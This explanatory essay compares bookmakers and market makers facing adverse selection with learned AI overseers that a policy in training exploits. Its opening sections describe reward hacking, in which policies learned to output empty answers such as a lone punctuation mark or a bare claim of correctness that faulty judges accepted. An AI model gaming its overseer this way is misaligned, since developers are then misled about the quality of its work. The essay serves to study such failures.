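# Adverse selection and the exploitation of learned overseers by optimized policies

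## What do a bookmaker and an AI overseer have in common?

AI developers often use one model, called an overseer, to grade another's work. The overseer gives each output a score or a verdict, and training then makes high-scoring outputs more common. A bookmaker similarly publishes its judgement of every match as odds, and its customers choose which of those judgements to bet against. It can therefore lose heavily even if almost all its odds are right, and an overseer can fail badly in the same way.

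Suppose a bookmaker quotes odds on a hundred tennis matches. On ninety-nine of them the odds are sound and leave an expected profit of 5p on every pound staked. On the last match the bookmaker has missed the news that one player is injured. It offers £2.50 for a winning £1 bet on the opponent, which would be fair if the opponent had a 40% chance of winning, but the real chance is 60%. Each pound staked on the opponent therefore returns £1.50 on average and costs the bookmaker 50p. If customers stake £1,000 on every match, the bookmaker expects to make £4,950 on the sound odds and lose at most £500 on the mistake. But if a few customers who have heard about the injury stake £20,000 on the opponent, the expected loss on that match is £10,000, about twice the profit from all the others, even though the odds are exactly as accurate as before.

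The second case is a real experiment. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems and used a judge model to decide which answers to reward. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, for six judges, and it ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. Several of these judges still accepted answers with no mathematics in them, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare assertion that the answer was correct. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 accepted the punctuation mark on 63% of problems, and in all three of its runs on hard problems, training made some such empty answer markedly more common. A judge with a lower balanced accuracy of 0.933 accepted the mark on only 13% of problems, and the same failure occurred in one of three runs.

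The original model hardly ever produced such answers, so Lyu and colleagues first added examples of them to its fine-tuning data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. The result is good evidence about what happens once a model can exploit a judge's weakness, but much weaker evidence about how often a model learns to do so unaided.

Average accuracy doesn't show how much a bookmaker or an AI overseer loses from its errors. An accuracy test weights each kind of case by how often it appears in the test, but the loss depends on how often bettors or the optimized policy present that kind of case. They present more of the kinds that benefit them.

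### How a model trains against a score

The model in training is the policy, and training it against an overseer means letting the overseer's scores decide how it changes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual loop. The policy receives a batch of prompts and generates outputs, the overseer scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The loop then starts again with fresh outputs, often for thousands of batches. In symbols, the change to the parameters θ after one output is proportional to

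Ψ × ∇θ log πθ(output | prompt)

The second factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that output more probable. Ψ is a score for how good the output was, and a negative Ψ reverses the direction. The overseer affects the calculation only through Ψ.

Lyu and colleagues set Ψ using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's Ψ is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the overseer accepts two of eight answers, and each accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and each rejected answer gets 0. The average is 0.25, so the accepted answers are 0.75 above it and the rejected ones 0.25 below. If one accepted answer is a correct solution and the other is a confident assertion with no working, both get the same Ψ. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the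 Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verification, conclude that in general GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

Developers can also use the scores to select outputs. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, the policy generates perhaps 10 to 30 outputs for each prompt, the overseer ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the best. Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n outputs to the user without fine-tuning the policy.

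### Overseers and their two kinds of error

An overseer may be a reward model, an LLM judge or a learned verifier. To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of outputs, ask people which they prefer, and train a model to give the preferred output a higher score. The standard version assumes that the probability of a person preferring output A to output B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 3 is neither good nor bad without another output's score to compare it with.

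An LLM judge is a general language model with written instructions for grading. It reads a prompt and one or two outputs and writes a verdict, and it may have had no special training. A learned verifier has a narrower task, usually to decide whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. The labels overlap in practice. Lyu and colleagues' judges, for example, are language models that do a verifier's work, and some were fine-tuned for it.

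Whatever the type, an overseer can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a bad output that the overseer accepts, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. The corresponding rates are conditional probabilities:

- false-positive rate = P(overseer accepts | output is bad)
- false-negative rate = P(overseer rejects | output is good)

A reward model only assigns scores, so in its case "accepts" has to mean that it scores an output higher than the competing outputs.

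Checkers differ in the kinds of errors they make. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones on the same problems. Accepting wrong answers is more worrying in training because it rewards the policy for something its developers do not want, whereas rejecting correct answers mostly slows learning.

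The 33.6% is the share of bad answers in that test that the verifier accepted. Another policy would produce different bad answers, so the rate depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 responses from their untouched policy for 14 known patterns of empty or manipulative answer and found 19 matches. A judge could accept all 19 and its measured accuracy would barely change. Once training has made one of the patterns common, the unchanged judge has a very different false-positive rate.

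Experiments with deliberately faulty checkers also suggest that a checker's error rate is a poor guide to the damage its errors do. In one that Gupta and Joshi report, a 7-billion-parameter policy reached 72% on MATH-500 even with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 76% with clean rewards. In another, on simple arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained a particular keyword, and the policy's accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differ, and both checkers followed fixed rules rather than learned ones. Still, a bookmaker would expect the contrast, because customers can put all their money on a pricing error they know how to recognize but can't target errors scattered at random.

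### Adverse selection

Economists call the bookmaker's trouble with the injured player adverse selection, the tendency of those who know more to take an offer mainly when it is mistaken in their favour. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their cars are good or bad but buyers do not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. That price is attractive to the owner of a bad car but too low for the owner of a good one, who keeps it.

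Akerlof shows with a little algebra how far this can go. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. At a price p up to 2, owners will sell only cars of quality below p, so the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No car sells at any price, even though a sale could benefit both owner and buyer. Akerlof finds the same pattern in health insurance, where the term "adverse selection" was already in use. As the premium rises, the people who still buy are those who are more and more certain they will need to claim.

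Bookmakers and stock dealers stay in business despite facing the same problem that can shut down a used-car market. The investment analyst Jack Treynor explained how in "The Only Game in Town", a 1971 article published under the pen name Walter Bagehot. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (Roşu, 2022) quotes the article's central remark, that a market maker, meaning a dealer who posts prices at which anyone may buy or sell, survives only if the gains from customers who trade because they need cash or an investment exceed the losses to customers who trade on information. The dealer also gains from people who wrongly believe they have special information, according to the summary of the article in *The Only Game in Town Trader Description* (Brigida, 2022). Here, "noise trader" refers to both profitable groups, since their orders carry no information about value. *Bid, Ask and Transaction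 Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) later turned the remark into a model of the spread, the gap between the dealer's selling and buying prices.

Ricki Heicklen, a former trader, applies the idea well beyond markets in a sequence of posts called *Adverse Selection*. The posts present it as a danger wherever people with unequal information deal with each other without cooperating. One example is the single empty carriage on a crowded train, which turns out to have no working air conditioning. Heicklen advises valuing an offer on the assumption that you will get it, because if nobody else took it, or somebody was glad to sell, that is evidence about its value. This usage is looser than Akerlof's, since the other passengers gain nothing when a newcomer walks into the hot carriage. The looser usage is helpful here because it includes selection that works against someone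 without anyone having planned it.

Applied to an overseer, the same advice would be to ask what a high score means given that a policy has been searching for high scores, though this is an inference from Heicklen's argument. AI research contains a similar idea. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes an opponent who uses a model of its victim to select the cases where the victim's own model performs poorly. The most obvious problem with the comparison is that this opponent has a purpose and a model of its victim, while a policy in training need not have either.

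### The comparison row by row

The remaining similarities concern defences against exploitation. A bookmaker can cap how much a given customer may bet (a stake limit) and change the odds or points handicap at which it accepts bets (moving the line). A developer has defences that look similar. It can limit optimization, either by drawing fewer outputs in best-of-n sampling or by subtracting from the reward a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. It can also retrain the overseer on the bad outputs it used to accept.

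| Market or bookmaker | Learned overseer | What the two would have to share |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted price or odds | Score or verdict | A standing offer, open to whatever the other side brings |
| Mispricing | False positive | An offer that pays more than the thing is worth |
| Informed order | Exploit: a kind of bad output that the overseer accepts and that training makes more common | Business that gathers where the offer is mistaken |
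| Stake limit | Limit on optimization | A cap on the damage from a mistake nobody has found yet |
| Line move | Retraining the overseer | A correction prompted by the other side's behaviour |

The entries in the first column come from economics and betting, and those in the second from machine learning. The pairings are inferences, and some are more secure than others. The second row is true almost by definition, while the fourth relies on the assumption that a penalty on the whole policy serves the same function as a limit on one customer. Later sections test each row.

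## How does a market maker survive trading against people who know more?

Treynor (1981) points out in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?* that a market maker's customers come from the much smaller group of investors who have a reason to trade, so they are not a random sample. The market maker usually can't tell which customers are informed, so it has to charge all of them for its losses to those who are. Glosten and Milgrom worked out how much it must charge, and when no charge is enough, by modeling a market maker whose only costs are its losses to better-informed customers.

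### The price of a single trade

Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chance. A market maker posts an ask, the price at which it will sell one unit, and a bid, the price at which it will buy one. Then a customer arrives. With probability μ, the customer is an informed trader who knows the value and buys if it is 100 or sells if it is 0. Otherwise the customer is a noise trader, who buys or sells with equal chance whatever the value. The market maker knows μ but not which kind of customer it faces, and competition from other market makers pushes its expected profit on each trade down to zero.

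If the dealer bought and sold at 50, the asset's average value, it would break even with noise traders and lose 50 to every informed one. To set the ask it needs the average value of the asset given that the customer has chosen to buy. The chance of a purchase depends on the value:

- P(buy | value is 100) = μ + (1 − μ)/2 = (1 + μ)/2
- P(buy | value is 0) = (1 − μ)/2

The two values are equally likely, so the overall chance of a purchase is ½, and Bayes' rule gives

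P(value is 100 | buy) = ½ × (1 + μ)/2 ÷ ½ = (1 + μ)/2

The break-even ask is 100 times this probability, or 50(1 + μ). The same reasoning for a sale gives a bid of 50(1 − μ), so the spread is 100μ. Heicklen's advice to value an offer assuming you will get it amounts to the same calculation.

If one customer in five is informed, the dealer sells at 60 and buys at 40. An informed trader buys only when the asset is worth 100 and sells only when it is worth 0, so the dealer loses 40 on each informed trade. Noise traders buy and sell regardless of the asset's value, which is 50 on average, so the dealer gains an average of 10 on each of their trades. Over a hundred customers, it expects to lose 20 × 40 = 800 to informed traders and gain 80 × 10 = 800 from noise traders. Every trade takes place at a wrong price, since the asset is never worth 60 or 40, but the dealer survives because it has chosen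 prices at which its expected gains and losses cancel.

The spread in this example rises linearly with the share of informed traders. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) derives a linear relation from more general assumptions, including that the dealer breaks even. A spread also keeps some informed traders away. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) traces this point to earlier work by Copeland and Galai, in which a trader whose advantage is smaller than the spread doesn't trade. For example, someone with a vague tip that the asset is worth 55 on average would not pay 60 for it.

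### What a losing trade teaches the dealer

The ask of 60 was the dealer's estimate of what the asset would be worth if somebody bought it. Once somebody does buy, 60 becomes the dealer's current estimate, and the dealer sets a new bid below 60 and a new ask above it.

The calculation is easiest in odds. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by (1 + μ)/(1 − μ), which is 1.5 when μ is 0.2, and each sale divides them by the same factor. The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 1.5 to 1 after a purchase, which is a probability of 60%. A second purchase would raise them to 2.25 to 1, or about 69.2%, so the new ask is 69.2. A sale would return them to 1 to 1, so the new bid is 50.

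Suppose the asset is worth 100 and five informed traders arrive in a row. They pay 60, 69.2, 77.1, 83.5 and 88.4, and the dealer loses 40, 30.8, 22.9, 16.5 and 11.6. The dealer raises its price after each purchase, so each loss is smaller than the last. Noise traders slow this process because their orders push the odds the wrong way as often as the right way. To be 99% sure that the asset is worth 100, the dealer needs 12 more purchases than sales. Purchases outnumber sales by 0.2 per trade on average, so this takes about 60 trades. If one customer in ten is informed, each order is weaker evidence and the dealer needs a surplus of 23 purchases, which takes about 230 trades. Glosten and Milgrom show that, when informed traders are few, doubling their share roughly doubles the spread at any given state of the dealer's beliefs and cuts the learning time to about a quarter. A larger share of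 informed customers therefore costs the dealer more at first but corrects its prices sooner.

That result assumes that the value stays fixed while the dealer learns it. Roşu lets the value drift randomly and finds that in the long run the share of informed traders has no effect on the spread. When fewer traders are informed, any one order is less likely to come from an informed trader, but the dealer's estimate is also further out of date, so an informed order indicates a larger error. These effects cancel exactly in the long run, and the spread then depends on how fast the value moves.

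The dealer in these models knows exactly what share of its customers are better informed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) dropped that assumption and had two pricing algorithms compete for a million customers in succession. Both used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the profit from each possible price. The algorithms started with no information about the asset or the customers and observed only their profit or loss after each customer, yet they learned to charge a wider spread when they faced adverse selection. They also charged more than the break-even price, because profits varied so much between customers that they never fully learned that undercutting each other was profitable. The algorithms soon raised their prices when the researchers made the asset more volatile, which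 made adverse selection more expensive. They didn't lower their prices when the researchers made it less volatile, because the higher profits reinforced the price they were already charging.

A customer who trades repeatedly can mislead a market maker that learns from trades. *Dynamic Learning and Market Making in Spread Betting Markets with Informed Bettors* (2022) finds that if a market maker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule but ignores the possibility of bluffing, an informed bettor can typically manipulate it and cause it very large losses. The paper proposes a family of "inertial" pricing policies, which balance learning against resistance to bluffs. One simple version comes close to the smallest loss achievable.

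### When the market closes

So far the noise traders have paid whatever the dealer asked. In a second version of the model, Glosten and Milgrom let them walk away. To keep the numbers comparable, suppose that noise traders' personal valuations of the asset range evenly from 0 to 100. A noise trader buys if their valuation is above the ask, sells if it is below the bid, and otherwise leaves. At an ask of A, a fraction (100 − A)/100 of noise traders will buy, and the dealer breaks even when

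μ × ½ × (100 − A) = (1 − μ) × (100 − A)/100 × (A − 50)

The left side is the expected loss to informed buyers, and the right side is the expected gain from noise traders who buy. Solving for the ask gives A = 50/(1 − μ), and the bid is 100 minus the ask.

| Share of informed traders | Ask if noise traders always trade | Ask if noise traders can leave | Noise traders who still buy |
|---|---|---|---|
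| 10% | 55 | 55.6 | 44% |
| 20% | 60 | 62.5 | 38% |
| 30% | 65 | 71.4 | 29% |
| 40% | 70 | 83.3 | 17% |
| 50% | 75 | 100 | none |

With 40% informed traders, the dealer would break even at an ask of 70 if half the noise traders still bought. Only 30% of them buy at that price, so the dealer loses money and has to raise the ask, which drives away more noise traders. The dealer breaks even once the ask reaches 83.3. When half the traders are informed, the dealer can't break even at any ask below 100, and at 100 nobody gains by buying. The same process empties Akerlof's used-car market.

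A closed market also tends to stay closed. The dealer learns from trades, so once trading stops, it learns nothing new and its informed customers keep their advantage. Glosten and Milgrom conclude that the market reopens only when the informed traders leave or their information gets out some other way. They suggest that everyone could do better if the dealer could lose money on some trades and recover it on others, for instance if it had some monopoly power.

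Das and Magdon-Ismail, in *Adapting to a Market Shock*, model a monopolist dealer trading an asset whose value has just changed. Traders have imperfect estimates of the new value, and the dealer's estimate is worse. When the dealer's uncertainty is more than about 1.5 times the typical error in a trader's estimate, the monopolist offers a narrower spread than competing dealers would. It loses money on the early trades, but the narrower spread attracts more trades, so it learns the value faster. It makes the money back later by charging more than a competitive dealer with the same beliefs. A dealer in a competitive market can't recover early losses this way, so it keeps its spread wider.

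Whether a market stays open can even depend on whether people expect it to. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) describes an extension by James Dow in which noise traders trade more when they expect a narrow spread, and the extra business lets the market maker afford one. When they expect a wide spread, they trade less and the spread is wide.

### An insider who decides how much to trade

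In Glosten and Milgrom's model each order is for a single unit, so an informed trader doesn't choose an order size. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, studied a single insider who chooses how much to trade. The asset's value v is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σ_v. Noise traders place a net order u, also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. The insider knows v but not u, and orders x shares. Dealers see only the total, y = x + u, and competition makes them set the price equal to the asset's expected value given y.

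Kyle's solution takes two steps. Suppose first that the price moves in proportion to net orders:

p = p₀ + λy

The number λ is how far each share of net buying moves the price. Noise orders average zero, so the insider expects a profit of x(v − p₀ − λx), and the most profitable order is x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The second step is to find the λ that dealers would choose if they expected that behaviour. Write the insider's order as β(v − p₀), where β = 1/(2λ). The dealers' best estimate of v is then a regression on total orders, and its slope is

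λ = Cov(v, y)/Var(y) = βσ_v² / (β²σ_v² + σ_u²)

Substituting β = 1/(2λ) and solving gives

λ = σ_v/(2σ_u) and β = σ_u/σ_v

Prices respond more to orders when the insider is likely to know something important, and less when there is more noise to mask her orders.

Suppose the average value of a share is £50, σ_v is £10 and σ_u is 1,000 shares. Then λ is half a penny per share. An insider who knows that the shares are worth £60 orders 1,000 of them, pays £55 each on average, and expects to make £5,000. If she ordered 2,000, she would push the expected price to £60 and make nothing on average. If she ordered 500, she would pay an average of £52.50 each but expect to make only £3,750. She holds back because every additional share raises the price of all the others, so nobody has to detect her or limit her order.

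The dealers break even, so the insider's profit comes from the noise traders. Her average profit over all the values the asset might have is σ_vσ_u/2, which is again £5,000 here. If noise trading doubles, λ halves, the insider orders twice as much and her profit doubles. The price is as accurate as before, because her larger orders add as much information as the extra noise hides.

The price the dealers end up with removes exactly half of their uncertainty, measured as variance. The insider's order has a standard deviation of βσ_v, which equals σ_u, so her orders vary exactly as much as the noise does. Total orders are therefore half information and half noise, and

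Var(v | y) = σ_v² − Cov(v, y)²/Var(y) = σ_v² − σ_u²σ_v²/(2σ_u²) = σ_v²/2

In the example, the variance falls from 100 to 50 and the standard deviation from £10 to about £7.

An insider who can trade in many rounds has another reason to hold back. Buying in one round raises the price she pays in later rounds, so she spreads her buying out. Kyle shows that as the rounds become very frequent, with the total amount of noise over the day unchanged, the price absorbs her information at a steady rate and reflects all of it by the close. Her expected profit is twice what she would make in a single round, or £10,000 in the example. At any moment her orders are a small part of the trading, but they keep pushing the price towards the true value, while the noise traders' orders have no consistent direction.

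The slow pace depends on there being only one insider. Vives reports work by Holden and Subrahmanyam in which several insiders have the same information. The insiders race to trade on it, and as trading becomes continuous, the price reflects all of it almost at once. Insiders with different pieces of information may instead wait for each other to reveal something. In another case Vives discusses, an insider has to disclose each trade before the next round. If she kept to Kyle's strategy, the first disclosure would reveal the asset's value, so she adds random amounts to her orders. The price still becomes accurate sooner than it would without disclosure.

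Kyle's linear formulas rely on the asset's value and the noise orders being normally distributed. *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games* (2023) instead allows only finitely many values and noise orders, and finds that an equilibrium in general requires randomized strategies. The details of Kyle's solution therefore depend on the normality assumption, though the insider's basic trade-off between the size of an order and its effect on the price does not.

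### What the dealer depends on

Dealers in these models rely on three conditions, and it is far from obvious that an AI overseer has any of them.

Noise traders have to pay for the dealer's losses. If every customer were informed, the first model would give quotes of 0 and 100, and no one would trade. Glosten and Milgrom note that people who differ only in what they know would not trade with each other, so somebody must want to trade for another reason. In *The Only Game in Town* (1995, a reprint of the 1971 article), Treynor argues that mistaken investors persist partly because they confuse the gains from a rising market with the gains from trading. Others forget the spread and reason that, because picking shares at random should break even, trading on any information must do better.

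The asset's true value also has to become known eventually. Glosten and Milgrom assume a date, such as an earnings announcement, after which nobody has an informational advantage, and in Kyle's model the asset's final value determines everyone's profits. The dealer learns from orders before then, but only because it knows how they relate to value. In practice, it would have to learn that relationship from earlier cases in which the value became known. Colliard and colleagues' algorithms could adapt without such knowledge because they learned the result of each trade immediately. A dealer that never found out what anything was worth could keep losing money to the same customers without knowing it.

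Finally, the dealer can refuse to trade. In the model, it does this by quoting prices that nobody will accept, so it gives up some information but loses no money. Exchanges sometimes limit this option by requiring designated market makers to keep quoting. *Market Making Obligations and Firm Value* argues that dealers lose money on trading when they must supply more liquidity than a competitive market would, and that somebody has to compensate them. The last row of the table gives an example. With half the customers informed and noise traders free to leave, a dealer that had to keep quoting 75 and 25 would lose an average of 6.25 per arriving customer.

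## How do bookmakers find and contain winning bettors?

The dealers in these models quote everybody the same price because they can't tell their customers apart. An online bookmaker has an account for every customer and a record of every bet, so it can accept £500 from one person and refuse £5 from the next at the same odds. It also protects itself as the dealers do, by building a margin into each bet and changing its prices.

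### The margin

Fair odds are the inverse of an outcome's probability. An outcome with a 50% chance should return £2 for a winning £1 bet, and a bookmaker that returns £1.91 keeps about 4.5p of each pound staked. American bookmakers typically charge this margin on point-spread bets, in which the customer bets on whether the favourite will win by more than a stated number of points. The customer risks $110 to win $100, and breaks even by winning a share w of bets such that

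100w = 110(1 − w), or w ≈ 52.4%

Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, writes the bookmaker's expected profit, per dollar that customers stand to win, as

(2 + v)(f + p − 2fp) − 1

Here f is the share of the money bet on the favourite, p is the chance that the favourite beats the line, and v is the commission (0.1). The second bracket is the average share of the money that loses. If either f or p is one half, the bracket is one half and the profit is v/2, or 5 cents. A bookmaker can therefore earn its margin by accurately predicting either match results or its customers' bets.

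Levitt found evidence against the popular account that bookmakers choose the second course and set the line to attract equal money on both sides. He studied 19,770 picks by 285 entrants in a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 National Football League (NFL) season. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on one side, and 60.6% of all picks were for favourites. Yet favourites had beaten the line in only 48.2% of games over 21 seasons. Levitt concludes that bookmakers knew their customers liked favourites and set lines that made favourites slightly worse bets. He estimates that this cut the customers' share of winning bets from 50% to 49.45%, which raises the profit in the formula from 5 cents to about 6.2 cents, an increase of 23%.

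Bookmakers can't push this much further, because anyone can bet on the other side. Visiting favourites beat the line in only 46.7% of games over the same period, so always betting against them would have made a small profit.

Levitt found no sign that any entrant had lasting skill, since success earlier in the season did not predict success later. But the entrants were in a contest that weighted every pick equally, and Levitt warns that customers outside the sample with large bankrolls could change the conclusions. The evidence that bookmakers tolerate lopsided betting is stronger. Paul and Weinbach, in *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*, found that favourites also attracted a disproportionate share of real bets on professional basketball at four bookmakers. Strumpf (2003), in *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, examined records seized from illegal bookmakers around New York. One large operation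 often won or lost $100,000 in a day on about $500,000 of bets.

The margin also depends on how closely customers watch prices. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* (Whelan and Hegarty, 2026) gives the example of a football match that Manchester City have an 80% chance of winning and Burnley a 20% chance. A City supporter who puts City's chance at 90% will accept a return of £1.11 on a £1 bet, when the fair return is £1.25. A Burnley supporter who puts Burnley's chance at 30% will accept £3.33 when the fair return is £5, and so gives up a much larger share of the stake. In the market models, this Burnley supporter is a noise trader. Across 150,000 bets on football matches, Whelan and Hegarty found that customers lost more heavily on outsiders. They found no such pattern in Asian handicap betting on the same matches, a competitive market whose customers are very sensitive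 to price.

### Moving the line

When bookmakers are unsure of a line, some limit their losses by opening the market days before the match with a low maximum stake. They watch who bets on which side and raise the maximum as the match approaches.

Suppose an opening line is wrong enough that one side will win 60% of the time. Each $110 bet on that side costs the bookmaker an average of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 110 = $16. If the maximum stake is $1,100 and five skilled customers bet that much before the line moves, the expected loss is $800. With a maximum of $55,000, it would be $40,000. Once the line is right, the bookmaker makes an average of $5 on each $110 bet and recovers the $800 from $17,600 of later business. The monopolist dealer in Das and Magdon-Ismail's model similarly loses money on early trades to learn the value sooner.

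The bookmaker learns faster if it knows whose bets to follow. In Glosten and Milgrom's multiplier, (1 + μ)/(1 − μ), μ is the chance that the customer is informed, and the bookmaker can use a different μ for each account. If a customer's record suggests a μ of 0.8, one bet multiplies the odds by 9. If μ is 0.02 for an ordinary customer, one bet multiplies them by about 1.04, and a surplus of 55 such bets on one side has the same effect as the single bet at 0.8. This goes beyond what Glosten and Milgrom modelled, but it explains why a bookmaker might move its line after a single bet from a customer it respects and ignore a rush of money from everyone else. Varying μ by account also gives the respected customer a reason to place misleading bets, a danger that *Dynamic Learning and Market Making in Spread Betting Markets with Informed Bettors* addresses.

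Line moves seem to correct errors. Gandar, Dare and colleagues (1998), in *Informed Traders and Price Variations in the Betting Market*, studied point spreads in professional basketball and found that line changes removed the biases in the opening lines by the time betting closed. They interpret this as evidence that informed traders are influential. Gandar, Zuber and Dare (2000), in *The Search for Informed Traders in the Totals Betting Market*, found the same for bets on total points scored. But a move that corrects an error doesn't prove that a skilled customer caused it, because a bookmaker may also respond to injury news or another bookmaker's line.

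Levitt describes a market in which lines moved much less. In the five days before an NFL game, the line changed 1.4 times on average, usually by half a point, and in 90% of games it finished within a point of Tuesday's line. Levitt explains this by arguing that the bookmakers already knew more than their customers. The difference between the sports may account for some of the contrast. Early bettors may also have corrected the worst football lines before Tuesday, in which case the later stability is partly the result of informed betting.

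### A winning strategy that ran into limits

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, set out to beat football bookmakers without forecasting any football. They assumed that the average odds across bookmakers were about right and looked for a bookmaker whose odds were much more generous than the average. The inverse of the average odds gives a consensus probability, from which they subtracted 0.05 to allow for the bookmakers' margin and leave a profit. They bet when

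best odds on offer > 1 / (consensus probability − 0.05)

If the average bookmaker returns £2 for a winning £1 bet, the consensus probability is 0.5 and the rule requires odds above 1/0.45, a return of about £2.22.

The first simulation of the rule covered 479,440 matches from 2005 to 2015, using the final odds from up to 32 bookmakers. The rule selected 56,435 bets and returned 3.5% on the money staked, while random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3%. The return was 9.9% on six months of odds collected between five hours and one hour before each match. Bets recorded but not placed over three further months would also have made a profit. An operator then placed 265 real bets of about $50 each and made $957.50.

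Within months, the bookmakers began to inspect bets by hand, refuse them or offer to accept less than $50. Four bookmakers would accept only about $24, $11.11, $10.45 and $1.25, respectively. Kaunitz and colleagues gave up, partly because the limits had spoiled their sample. They suspected that the bookmakers weren't limiting bets at random, and that adverse selection might therefore make the bets they could still place worse than those they couldn't.

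A random strategy would have done as well as the method about one time in eleven over the recorded and real bets combined (p = 0.089), so the case that the method works depends mainly on the simulations. The bookmakers still acted on a few hundred small bets spread over several firms. That was too few for anyone to distinguish skill from luck by the profits, so they must have been looking at something else, most likely the kind of bet the customers chose.

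With this strategy, the researchers were "informed" customers even though their forecasts were no better than the bookmakers'. They needed only a simple way to find the odds that were out of line. By analogy, a policy could exploit an overseer without being better at the task the overseer is judging.

### Which customers get restricted?

*Commercial restrictions by betting operators* (Rhodes, 2025) reports data that Britain's Gambling Commission collected from some of the largest online bookmakers, which used to keep such figures to themselves. Of the 14,923,840 accounts that placed a bet in 2024, the firms had restricted 643,779 (4.31%) for commercial reasons. Some accounts faced more than one restriction.

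| Restriction | Share of active accounts | Share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower maximum stake | 2.68% | 62.17% |
| Account closed | 2.23% | 51.69% |
| All betting withdrawn, account left open | 0.83% | 19.15% |
| Barred from certain markets | 0.25% | 5.72% |

The stake limits are severe. Firms held about 59% of stake-limited accounts below 10% of the normal maximum stake, and 22% at no more than 1%. These shares are approximate because of some double counting. A customer limited to 1% could bet £5 where an ordinary customer could bet £500.

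Of the restricted accounts, 46.78% were in profit over their lifetime and 51.29% were in loss. Among all active accounts, 25.42% were in profit. These percentages imply that the firms had restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss. Winning accounts were therefore between two and three times as likely as losing ones to be restricted, although more than nine in ten had no restriction.

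Profit is a poor guide to skill. After 100 point-spread bets at the usual $110 to win $100, a skilled bettor who wins 55% of bets has about a 31% chance of being behind, and an ordinary bettor who wins 50% has about the same chance of being ahead. A bookmaker that relied on profits to identify skilled bettors would need a long time to do so and would lose money to them in the meantime.

Massachusetts has better evidence on what bookmakers look at. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) includes an analysis of customers' stake limits and whether they tended to get better odds than those available when betting closed. Customers who consistently did so were more likely to have a reduced limit, and those who did not were more likely to have a raised one. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs. Bookmakers had limited 0.64% of accounts,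 and about 70% of these could bet less than a quarter of the default maximum. The British figure is higher partly because it includes closed accounts and leaves out customers who placed no bets that year.

Vixio's *Operators Explain Wagering Limits To Massachusetts Regulators* reports that bookmakers told the same regulator they often limit customers for their behaviour rather than for winning or losing. The two accounts are compatible, since seeking out odds that are about to shorten is a behaviour that tends to cost the bookmaker money. Since June 2026 Massachusetts has required bookmakers to give limited customers a specific reason. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* describes notices that mention arbitrage, coordinated betting and attempts to exploit delays in live odds. Two DraftKings letters quoted in Edelstein's (2026) *Bettors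 In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited* contain the same garbled phrase, which suggests that the company used a template.

These signals help explain the losing half of the British accounts. Some of the customers may have been skilled but unlucky. Others may have been arbitrageurs, who back opposite outcomes at different firms when the combined odds guarantee a profit. One of the two bets must lose each time, so an arbitrageur can be behind at one firm while ahead overall. The rest were presumably ordinary customers whom the bookmaker had misjudged. The Commission's figures don't separate these groups, so half is not an estimate of how often bookmakers misjudge customers. In Massachusetts, several recipients of the new notices denied doing what the letters alleged, according to Straight to the Point's *Take It To The Limit*, a gambling-industry newsletter.

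Bookmakers have good reason to tolerate restricting some ordinary customers by mistake. Suppose an ordinary customer stakes £1,000 a year and loses 5% of it, while a skilled bettor stakes £50,000 and wins 5%. The bookmaker makes £50 from the first and loses £2,500 to the second. It would break even by turning away fifty ordinary customers to stop one skilled bettor, so it gains from restricting any account with more than about a 2% chance of belonging to a skilled bettor. With these invented but plausible figures, a screening rule could be profitable even if most of the accounts it restricted belonged to ordinary customers.

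The mistakes also last. When the Massachusetts regulator checked the same accounts about six months later, most had the same limit even if their record against the closing odds had changed substantially. A tight limit gives a bookmaker fewer bets that could reveal its error, but these bookmakers seem to have had new evidence and not acted on it. The regulator's staff proposed, among other remedies, a compulsory manual review every six months.

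### What the bookmaker loses

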